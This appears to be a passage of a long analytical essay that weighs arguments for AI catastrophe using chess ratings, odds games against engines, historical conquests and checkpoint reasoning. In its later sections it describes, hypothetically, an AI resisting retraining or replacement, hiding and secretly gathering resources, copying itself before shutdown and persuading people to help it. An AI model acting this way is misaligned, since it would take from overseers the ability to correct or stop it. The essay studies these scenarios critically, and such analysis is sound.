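Ngo, who made the "second species" argument, has suggested how players of limited ability should reason about stronger ones. If your opponent makes a move that looks surprisingly bad, you should suspect that they have seen a tactic you missed. If you are behind, you should aim for complicated positions in which your opponent might make a mistake, and if you are ahead, you should play solidly, even if you give up some of your lead. More generally, you should judge a position partly by the fact that your opponent chose to enter it.

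How much to read into that choice depends on what else the opponent could have done. A player who gives up a queen for no visible reason is probably setting a trap if they had plenty of good moves, but may be desperate if they were already losing. Ngo also makes an exception for positions that you can evaluate reliably. If you can see a checkmate in one move, your opponent is much more likely to have blundered than to have a plan to survive it. He doesn't have a full theory of how to combine these judgements, because the value of each position depends on what both players could have done everywhere else in the game.

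The exception is important because without it, every mistake by a capable system would count as further proof of its skill. Something close to this happened in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that when AlphaGo doesn't play the move you think is best, you should conclude that you were wrong about the move. He wrote, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." He wrote this after AlphaGo had won the second game and posted it while the program was winning the third. AlphaGo then played some strange moves in the fourth game and lost.

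Yudkowsky added a note admitting that the loss had surprised him and had at least partly invalidated his argument. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He did not withdraw the same claims about chess, where programs had been clearly better than every human for years. Two or three wins by a new program are not enough to establish that its apparent mistakes are never real, but years of results against the best human players come much closer.

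### What a chess rating measures

Chess players summarise such results in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points lower than the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 50%. A player 200 points behind expects 24%, and one 400 points behind expects 9%. At 800 points the formula gives

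E = 1 / (1 + 10²) = 1/101 ≈ 1%

so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games, which might be one win or two draws. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

The formula can also be used to estimate the rating gap from a match score. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. That is a score of 58%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only about 58 points. On that evidence Deep Blue was the better player, but 98% confidence that it would win the next game would have been far too high. Confidence that the stronger player will win should therefore range from slightly more than even odds to near certainty, depending on the size of the gap.

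The size of the gap is worked out from game results, not by inspecting the players' brains or reading a program's code. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 20. Someone who beats an opponent rated 800 points higher gains almost 20 points, and someone who loses such a game drops only 0.2. If a rating is badly wrong, the player's results soon start to correct it. We can still compare players who have never met through the opponents they share, and the opponents those opponents share. The 1% figure therefore summarizes a very large number of recorded games, most of them between other people.

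A single rating can predict who will win at chess because chess skills tend to go together. In *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), a character called Tessa compares a rating gap to one big arrow that stands in for many small ones. Each small arrow is a difference in skill at some kind of position, and most of them point roughly the same way. In a comparison between AI systems and people, the small arrows may point in all directions, which is close to Pinker's complaint about treating intelligence as a quantity. A system that proves theorems better than anyone but manages a warehouse poorly has no overall rating until somebody specifies the contest.

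The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues from game ratings that a machine only slightly but consistently better than people at most things could take all power from them. Its example is a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so a player 12,000 points above an ordinary match would have odds of about 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The arithmetic is correct and is the same kind that Elo uses. But the odds apply to a game with teams, rules and a ranking, and nobody has a ranking that includes both humanity and a superintelligence.

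### Four conditions, and whether AI meets them

The chess prediction is sound because the opponent's goal is known and directly opposed to yours, the rules are fixed, and the opponent has a measured record against comparable players.

Yudkowsky is explicit that this kind of prediction requires a known goal. He can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do, and he can predict that he will reach the airport because his friend knows the city and wants him to catch the flight. His essay on AlphaGo applies the idea to a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. He suggests predicting its behaviour by imagining a time machine that always produces whichever action will lead to the most paperclips. This method works because the example specifies the goal. Vingean uncertainty lets us predict only that a very capable system will probably get what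 it wants. If we don't know what it wants, we can't infer from this what will happen to us.

Knowing what many goals have in common can partly substitute for knowing a system's particular goal. Arbital describes a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could recognise that it was built to move energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals also call for the same intermediate steps, which Yudkowsky and others call instrumental convergence, so we might be able to predict that a capable system will gather energy and other resources whatever its final aim. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how much the system would try to gather and whether it would avoid taking resources from people, both of which depend on the goal.

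The comparison with chess is weakest in its assumption of direct opposition. In chess one side's win is the other side's loss, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, so its conflict with Kasparov was a given. That a superintelligence would be in conflict with humanity is a separate premise, step 3 of the basic argument, and it doesn't follow from greater capability. If Yudkowsky's friend becomes a better driver, Yudkowsky becomes more confident of catching his flight. But if the friend secretly wants him to miss it, being a better driver makes it more certain that he will. Skill makes the result more predictable in both cases, but which result to predict depends on what the driver wants.

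*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* avoids this problem by defining intelligence as the capacity to choose what happens even against active opposition. It infers that building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control to it. But an AI that could win a fight against humans would not necessarily start one.

A defender can try to derive the conflict from instrumental convergence. If nearly every goal requires resources, and people hold those resources and might switch the system off, then nearly every goal brings the system into conflict with people. If that argument succeeds, it provides the missing premise. But it is an argument about goals, so it has to be judged by evidence about what trained systems pursue, and the fact that grandmasters beat beginners doesn't support it.

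Fixed rules limit what even an unbeatable player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game there is no list of legal moves, so a clever attacker may find a route that nobody thought to guard. The defenders also have more options, since they can cut the power, refuse access to a laboratory or bring in more people halfway through. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces, except in an odds game, where the stronger player starts with fewer.

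Yudkowsky thinks that the lack of fixed rules favours the more intelligent side overall, because a world that nobody fully understands has more surprises left to find. He is probably right about many domains, though not all. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* acknowledges that extra intelligence is useless at tic-tac-toe, because people can already work out the best play. It may also be useless on a problem with one good solution among countless equally bad alternatives, if nothing indicates when a search is getting closer. Greater intelligence is an advantage where more thinking keeps producing better results. Someone predicting an AI victory has to claim that this would be true of the contest, which is a claim about the world as well as about the AI.

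AI systems have measured records in chess, Go, mathematics and programming, which are good evidence for step 1, but no system has a record of trying to take control from humanity. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes the closest equivalent in chess. Its writer would bet their life savings that the program AlphaZero could beat all the world's grandmasters working together at one move a day. Nobody has held that match, but the bet looks safe because the best players have been losing to strong programs individually for many years. The post also warns that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

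A contest between a superintelligence and humanity has no such series of smaller results behind it. Farnam Street quotes a passage in which the philosopher Karl Popper says that we can't test a general law if we only ever observe one unique process. Watching a single caterpillar develop, however carefully, won't teach us that caterpillars turn into butterflies. We haven't observed even one conflict with a superintelligence, so nobody can justify 99% confidence in the prediction the way a chess player can, though it could still be right.

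These gaps weaken a reasoning exercise much less than they weaken a forecast. Someone who grants that a system is hostile and has a very large advantage in the abilities that matter should expect it to win, even without a description of how.

### Can anyone predict what nobody has discovered yet?

Popper also gave a more general reason to distrust such forecasts. According to Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences human history, and that because we can't predict this growth by rational methods, we can't predict the course of history. If a superintelligence defeated us, it would presumably use inventions that don't exist yet, and Popper's argument seems to imply that nobody can foresee such a defeat.

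When Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, asked the physicist David Deutsch why the future of civilisation is unpredictable, Deutsch gave the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. They couldn't have included nuclear power, because people had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could produce energy. Predicting the discovery in detail would have required already having made it. As Deutsch put it, "You can't know knowledge that you don't know." He calls a conclusion drawn from present knowledge a prediction, and a claim to know what nobody can know yet a prophecy. Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* also describes this distinction.

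This argument about knowledge is very close to Vinge's principle, because in both cases someone who could state the clever idea in advance would already have it. But we can still predict who will win, or that somebody will solve a problem, without knowing how they will do it. Chess programming is an example. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two computer scientists $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978, according to *Chess and Informatics*. The scientists couldn't have described the program that would do it. Levy won the bet, beating Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5, but a program defeated a grandmaster in 1988 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The scientists had correctly predicted that programmers would find what was needed, but it took longer than they expected.

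Deutsch goes further than this reply allows. In a sentence that Zender quotes, he says that when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of something, no good explanation can predict its outcome, "or the probability of an outcome". Taken literally, this seems too strong, because Kasparov came up with new ideas at the board and his rating still gave accurate odds. A supporter of Deutsch could answer that a chess idea is a small piece of knowledge in a very restricted area, and the future of civilisation is not restricted like that. That is fair, but it turns a point of logic into a question of degree, and people can then argue over how restricted a given forecast is. Deutsch himself accepts predictions of the orbit of Mars, provided nothing intervenes.

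The second half of his example is a more serious problem for people who forecast catastrophe. Suppose someone in 1900 had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming. They might have concluded that the world would burn much less coal and oil and avoid global warming. They would have been wrong, because they didn't know that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. Other people's new ideas can change the effects of a discovery, even one we know is coming. Similarly, someone who is sure that AI systems will become extremely inventive still doesn't know what ways of controlling them people will have invented by then, perhaps with help from earlier AI systems. Chess ratings avoid this problem because they reflect how well both players come up with ideas.

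The objection has less force against a conditional claim. In an argument that begins "if a system were far better than all of us at finding new ideas, and were working against us", the system's greater inventiveness is a premise, so nobody has to predict it. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he was describing tendencies and not making unconditional predictions about history. And if Deutsch is right that nobody can give a probability for such an outcome, a sceptic who uses his argument to reject a 10% chance of catastrophe can't justify saying the chance is one in a million either.

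## When does greater ability fail to decide the outcome?

Greater ability fails to decide a contest when the other side has a large enough advantage in resources, or when the contest offers too few chances to use skill. Chess players can measure how much material makes up for a given gap in skill by playing odds games.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared fighting a very capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight don't matter. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, tested the comparison on Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Titotal has an estimated rating of about 1,100, against 3,549 for Stockfish. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games.

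Titotal then took pieces away from Stockfish. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen, and two out of four without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal played about 30 more before winning. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

Titotal's method was to trade pieces. On the usual scale a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a player whose opponent has no queen starts 39 points to 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the advantage grows to 50%, at 27 to 18, and the opponent has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts stuck in a corner. Stockfish had usually won back most of the material before titotal could get the rook into play.

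Titotal concludes that a large enough imbalance in resources can always defeat greater intelligence, so it isn't "obvious" that brains will beat brawn. This is a good answer to Miles, whose argument would also imply that an amateur can't beat Stockfish when Stockfish plays without a queen. But titotal acknowledges that this leaves open how large the imbalance would have to be outside chess.

The experiment also underestimates what a strong player can do with a handicap. Stockfish looks for the move that would be best against a perfect opponent, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. In a comment on the forum version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader compares this to a hostile AI that never sends a dangerous recipe to a biology lab because it assumes that the lab's staff are as clever as it is and would see what the recipe was for. Another reader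 noticed that Stockfish's king often runs away in lost endgames to delay checkmate as long as possible. That makes the opponent's win easier, because the king no longer helps defend.

### Engines built for odds games

Volunteers have since built versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman tunes these bots and runs them on his home computers. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the training uses between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically between a Leela network and a program that imitates human players. One of his colleagues adds that Leela always plays the side with the missing piece, so it learns which good moves people tend to miss.

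These bots are far harder to beat. The table gives Kaufman's estimates of who would score 50% against them, using ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation. The blitz estimates, from March 2025, appear in the replies to titotal's post. The classical estimates come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Missing from Leela's side | Even match in blitz (5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move) | Even match in classical chess (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) |
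|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nobody, including Magnus Carlsen | About 2,600, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | Perhaps the world's top five | About 2,400, an international master |
| Two knights | No estimate | About 2,000 |
| Queen | Between 2,300 and 2,400 | No estimate |

titotal, an amateur rated 1,100, could beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, but it takes a master to break even with Leela under the same handicap. The clock may explain part of the difference, since titotal doesn't mention playing with one. Most of it probably comes from training Leela to exploit human mistakes, because Leela isn't anywhere near a thousand points stronger than Stockfish in ordinary chess.

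Match results fit the blitz estimates fairly well. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that Levy Rozman, an international master, beat the queen-odds bot 3–2. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Only Jeffery Xiong did, 20–14, though players rated above the bot also tried. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that players generally took more than 70 moves to beat the bot.

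Extra time helps human players a great deal. In Jerusalem in November 2025, players with an average rating of 2,166 had 90 minutes each, while Leela played at blitz speed without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2,321. With the same handicap in blitz games against members of the world's top 50, its performance rating had been 2,909. Slow play therefore gave the humans an advantage of about 600 rating points. They still needed near-perfect play to win. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. The estimate for knight odds is less certain than the one for rook odds because the event included only two classical games at knight odds.

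In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) collected games from the website Lichess with larger handicaps, from two knights up to a queen and both rooks, and sorted them by the human's rating and the time limit. Gillen suspects that these records overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder setting, and many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players were playing for prize money and had plenty of time.

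A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, after several attempts, when it played without bishops or knights. With so few pieces, Leela had few possible moves, and the beginner could check each one for danger. The commenter had lost every game when Leela was missing only its queen. Taking away a skilled player's resources therefore reduces its strength and also gives it less chance to use its skill, because it has fewer options to choose from.

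A handicap is also worth less when the weaker player can't make use of it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an international master, perhaps 600 for a player rated 1,800, and about 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Humanity has most of the world's factories, weapons and power stations, but their value in a conflict with a superintelligence depends on how well people could coordinate their use. One of titotal's critics thinks that in real life humans are like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. If so, these resources are worth very little, but nobody has a rating scale that could settle the question.

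### Where skill runs out

In some contests, such as tic-tac-toe, a competent player can always force a draw, no matter how good the opponent is. Chess is probably also a draw with perfect play, which is why Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects ratings to stop rising at around 4,000.

University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes, reaches a similar figure by supposing that today's best engines could score at least 25% against any possible opponent. Putting that score into the Elo formula gives the largest possible gap, d:

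1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) = 0.25, so d = 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191

If the supposition is right, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, so perfect play would be rated somewhere between 3,500 and 4,000. The notes call the 25% figure plausible, but nobody has proved it. The limit also protects only a player who is already close to perfect, because a beginner can't find the drawing moves even if chess is a draw in theory.

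Skill also has limited value in systems too chaotic to predict far ahead. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as precisely then adds two days of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds only about 20, because a thousand is about ten doublings. A superintelligence could measure and calculate much better than we do and still have little idea what the weather will be next year. This counts against stories in which an AI sets off a long chain of events and foresees every step, but less against those in which it keeps checking the results and adjusting, as a driver does in traffic. A reply to titotal's post adds that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

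Greater ability also adds little to tasks that people already do nearly as well as anyone could. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of forks: most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle, so even a brilliant designer can't make one that is twice as good. Grace guesses that many other tasks leave a lot of room for improvement, especially those where thinking time is the main constraint. Competitive tasks usually leave room too, because you only have to be better than your opponent.

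### How close are people to the ceiling?

Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wider than people assume, and that the best humans may not be far from the top. A human beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Carlsen's 2,882. If perfect play is about 3,600, the best human is roughly 2,500 points above a beginner and only 700 below perfection. This contradicts the common picture in which a village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale, with AI far above both.

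The comparison holds even if the ceiling, perfect play, is rated 4,000, as Friedel thinks. Carlsen would then be about 1,100 points below it, which is still less than half his distance from a beginner. But a gap that is small next to the human range can still be decisive. A player 700 points behind can expect a score of less than 2%, and one 1,100 points behind about one point in 560 games. In blitz, engines can now give up a knight and still easily beat the best humans. So Vinding is right about the width of the human range in chess, but it doesn't follow that the best humans could compete with a player near the ceiling.

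Draws also compress the top of the rating scale. Two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, and the rating formula counts those draws as evidence that they are equal. One of them may still be much better at creating problems for a weaker opponent, as Leela is in odds games. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game, and contests such as designing weapons or persuading voters may leave much more room for greater skill to matter.

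Vinding also points out that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice at chess to beating Kasparov. If AI systems took as long to cross the range of human ability in other fields, people would have time to notice and respond. But AlphaGo Zero crossed that range in Go in only three days, so AI won't necessarily take long to cross the range even where it is wide.

### Is intelligence an overwhelming advantage?

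The argument for catastrophe assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually overcome any initial disadvantage in money, allies or legal rights, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe this. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people who elect them. AI systems also start without property or votes, and people have reason to distrust an AI worker whose goals they can't check.

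Grace, like the critics of the chimpanzee comparison, thinks people owe their power more to shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project had John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, and still took about 100,000 people several years. By this reasoning, a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would make a valuable employee but wouldn't produce better weapons than a whole country could. The people it faced would also have AI tools.

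These arguments are strong against the idea that one system slightly above human level would quickly take over, but weaker against systems far above human level or very many systems working together. Grace accepts that a set of AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take control. The arguments are also weaker in fields where beating the best individual means beating everyone. If no mathematician can solve a problem, adding more mathematicians of the same ability may not help, and the first system to solve it has overtaken the whole profession.

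The evidence about income is harder to apply. Most clever people aren't trying to take power, and those who are face laws, police and rivals about as clever as they are. The figures show that a moderate advantage in intelligence brings moderate rewards when people mostly cooperate, but they don't measure what a very large advantage would achieve in a conflict. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

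### Mexico, Peru and Vietnam

People who think a small, capable force can defeat a much larger one often point to the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the middle of an army of many thousands. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. There is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their advantage was technology and experience.

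Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and Cortés recovered only because the Tlaxcalans took his men in. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war had divided the Inca empire. Without disease and local allies, both expeditions would probably have failed.

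The epidemics were luck, but the alliances were partly skill, since Cortés saw that the Aztecs had enemies and made use of them. People today are at least as divided, and an AI system might be able to recruit some of them against others. The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that an outnumbered side can win, though it doesn't show that superior technology alone is enough.

In the Vietnam War, by contrast, greater ability did not bring the United States victory. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had run the Ford Motor Company and filled his department with talented analysts, who tracked the war with statistics such as the number of enemy dead. By 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam and vastly more firepower than its opponents. It withdrew its forces in 1973, and North Vietnam won the war two years later. The planners were very good at analysing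 what they could count, but they badly misjudged how long their opponents would keep fighting.

Politics explains much of the American defeat in Vietnam. American leaders feared that invading the North would bring China into the war, their own voters turned against it, and the South Vietnamese government had little popular support. The Soviet Union and China supplied the North, whose leaders had already beaten the French and may have understood this kind of war better than anyone in Washington. An AI system wouldn't have to face voters or worry about casualties at home, so some of the reasons for the American failure wouldn't apply to it, but it could also misjudge people's determination. Advocates pick both the conquests and Vietnam for their outcomes, so neither helps much in estimating how often the more capable side wins.

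### Why would an AI accept the handicap?

An AI system with few resources could decline to fight, unlike a chess player who starts without a queen and has to play anyway. In the replies to titotal's post, one reader argues that a clever but weak side would cooperate, make alliances, hide and gather resources in secret, so a story in which it goes to war too early gives it a worse plan than a person would choose. In titotal's best case for humanity, people discover a hostile AI while it still depends on them for electricity, when they could fire a missile at its servers. Whether they would discover it that early also depends on skill, both theirs at detecting it and the AI's at hiding.

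This reply makes the odds games much less reassuring, but waiting also has disadvantages for the AI. Its developers might retrain it or replace it with a newer system that has different goals, so it might have to choose between acting with a poor chance of success and never acting. It would also have to judge when it had become strong enough, with no earlier contests to learn from. And if it behaves well for years because it can't yet win, people can use those years to improve their defences.

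Real life has neither turns nor fixed rules. The chess engine Leela must wait for its opponent to move, whereas a fast AI could act many times before people responded. One reader cites Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes, as a sign that modern institutions are easy to bring down. Another replies that the British government could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's savings. Defenders can also change the rules if they notice the attack in time.

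The strongest part of the reply is that resources can grow. A side that starts with a thousandth of its opponent's resources and doubles them every year will catch up in about ten years if the opponent's stay level. Grace doubts that AI systems would accumulate resources this way, because the income from their work goes to their owners. A reader of titotal's post objects that ownership is mostly a legal idea. A company could own a power station and still be unable to run it if the software that controls it stopped following its instructions.

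## Must an argument for AI catastrophe say how it would happen?

The day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The article gave two broad paths: people using AI to make weapons, and people losing control of AI. Sceptics often find answers like this too vague to take seriously. An argument for catastrophe doesn't have to name a weapon, but anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe should be able to say what an AI system would need in order to cause one.

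### The case for demanding a mechanism

A minister who hears that AI will probably destroy humanity by means nobody can describe can't tell which observations would count against the warning, what prevention would cost, or whether to spend money on guarding power stations or training diplomats. An epidemiologist who expects a pandemic can at least say how the disease would spread, so others can check the calculation and work out what closing the airports would achieve.

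"It will think of something" is also suspect because it can support any conclusion. A superintelligence that could find an unknown way to kill us could presumably also find an unknown way to get what it wants without killing us, and a friendly one could find an unknown way to protect us. Vingean uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. A chess player can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how, but only if the opponent is trying to win.

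Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a related charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the book relies on parables and that its theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. They ask for a theory that has passed tests on weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. They point out that a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They mainly doubt step 3 of the basic argument, that the systems' goals would conflict with ours, so even a perfect account of how an AI would win wouldn't satisfy them.

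Some people who worry about AI catastrophe accept that they should say how it would happen. Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who ask "But how?" with scenarios in which AI kills everyone. They think large institutions need public support to act, and that even people who find such scenarios believable can feel odd being the first to mention them.

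### Where could people intervene?

The most useful version of the demand comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who ask in their July 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* what would have to happen for a rogue AI to cause extinction. They find that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. None of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't hunt, and people decide how much energy it uses.

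The essay, like the comparison with bees, suggests that a superintelligence would preserve people for as long as it needed them. It would stop needing them only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation could all run without human workers. Reaching such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could stop. Giving AI systems control of weapons of mass destruction would be another such checkpoint.

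Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate this reasoning as premises. A threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could intervene at any of them, so people are able to prevent the catastrophe. The paper lists five decisions:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
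- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat

Pinker relied on the first of these when he said that the way to deal with a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on the last in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mostly because of what malicious people might do with it.

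Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the four checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would do much to stop it. The system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer networks, and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. They think the decision to build is a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and all refrain from building it. In 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause, and no leading lab joined.

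The paper's doubts about the first checkpoint are well supported, but it dismisses the other four too quickly. It infers what a superintelligence could do largely from its definition as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Whether a chip factory can run without staff depends on robots as well as intelligence, and there may be limits to what anyone can persuade a suspicious engineer to do. Unless someone investigates those limits, the reply is a more careful assertion that a superintelligence will find a way.

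The checkpoint argument has a gap of its own. It concludes that people *could* intervene, while a forecaster needs to know whether they *would*. Suppose that at each of five checkpoints people have a 50% chance of stopping the catastrophe. If the five chances are independent, the probability of getting past all of them is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

But the same commercial rivalry might weaken people's resolve every time. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of living in a careful world, where each checkpoint works 90% of the time, or a careless one, where each works 10% of the time. Each checkpoint still works half the time on average, but the probability of getting past all five is now

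0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

This is ten times as high. A long list of checkpoints is reassuring only if whatever makes people fail at one doesn't also make them fail at the rest.

Barnett and colleagues add that every new generation of AI is a chance to correct mistakes. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, similar to that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that time, developers can see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gradual future that ends badly anyway. People patch one fault after another and things are mostly fine, until one ordinary day AI systems acting together become able to push humanity aside. Slow progress gives developers time to fix only the faults that appear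 before that day, so the two arguments differ on whether all the dangerous faults would appear early enough.

### What does refuting one route achieve?

People who refuse to name a method have a good reason. If they say an AI would use an engineered disease, a critic can explain why quarantine would save many people, and the audience may conclude that the critic has dealt with the whole danger.

The critic has dealt with only part of it. A catastrophe by disease is one way for a catastrophe to happen, so

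P(catastrophe) ≥ P(catastrophe by disease)

Each added detail makes a story less probable or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged. If a scenario has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Critics who object that the whole story probably won't happen are correct, but the same is true of any detailed story about the future, including optimistic ones.

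To see how much refuting a route lowers the risk, suppose a hostile superintelligence has four routes to victory: engineered disease, war between states, control of the economy, and political power gained by persuasion. Each has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. The system fails only if all four routes fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. The table shows how the probability changes as critics prove routes impossible. In the last row, critics have refuted nothing, but every route needs the same scarce capability.

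| Routes still open | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All four | 76% |
| Three | 66% |
| Two | 51% |
| One | 30% |
| All four, but each needs a capability that the AI has only a 20% chance of getting | 15% |

Proving that disease can't work lowers the total probability by only 10 percentage points, although disease had a 30% chance of working. This is because in about two-thirds of the cases where disease would have succeeded, another route would have too.

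Assuming that the routes are independent favours the worried side. If a critic shows that three routes fail for the same reason, we also have grounds to doubt the fourth, and every figure in the column should be lower. The inequality also sets only a minimum for the probability of the general claim. If every route anyone can describe looks hopeless, a high probability has to rest on routes nobody has described, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why there should be so many of them.

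Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the end of a process is predictable when almost all paths lead to it. They say ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than the one in their book, but they had no room for them. They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This challenge is useful, but finding a flaw in one of these stories removes only that story's share of the chance that we survive.

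An argument for AI catastrophe can describe a general mechanism that doesn't depend on any particular weapon but is specific enough to investigate. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. Researchers can investigate this by, for example, estimating how many copies of a system the world's chips could run.

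### When one obstacle blocks every route

Mechanism matters most when all the routes share a requirement, as in the last row of the table. That requirement reduces the danger more than disproving three of the four routes would, and people can work on it without knowing which route an AI would take.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for such limits in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that any such scenario would face the same obstacle, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and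 too widely scattered for any weapon to reach them all.

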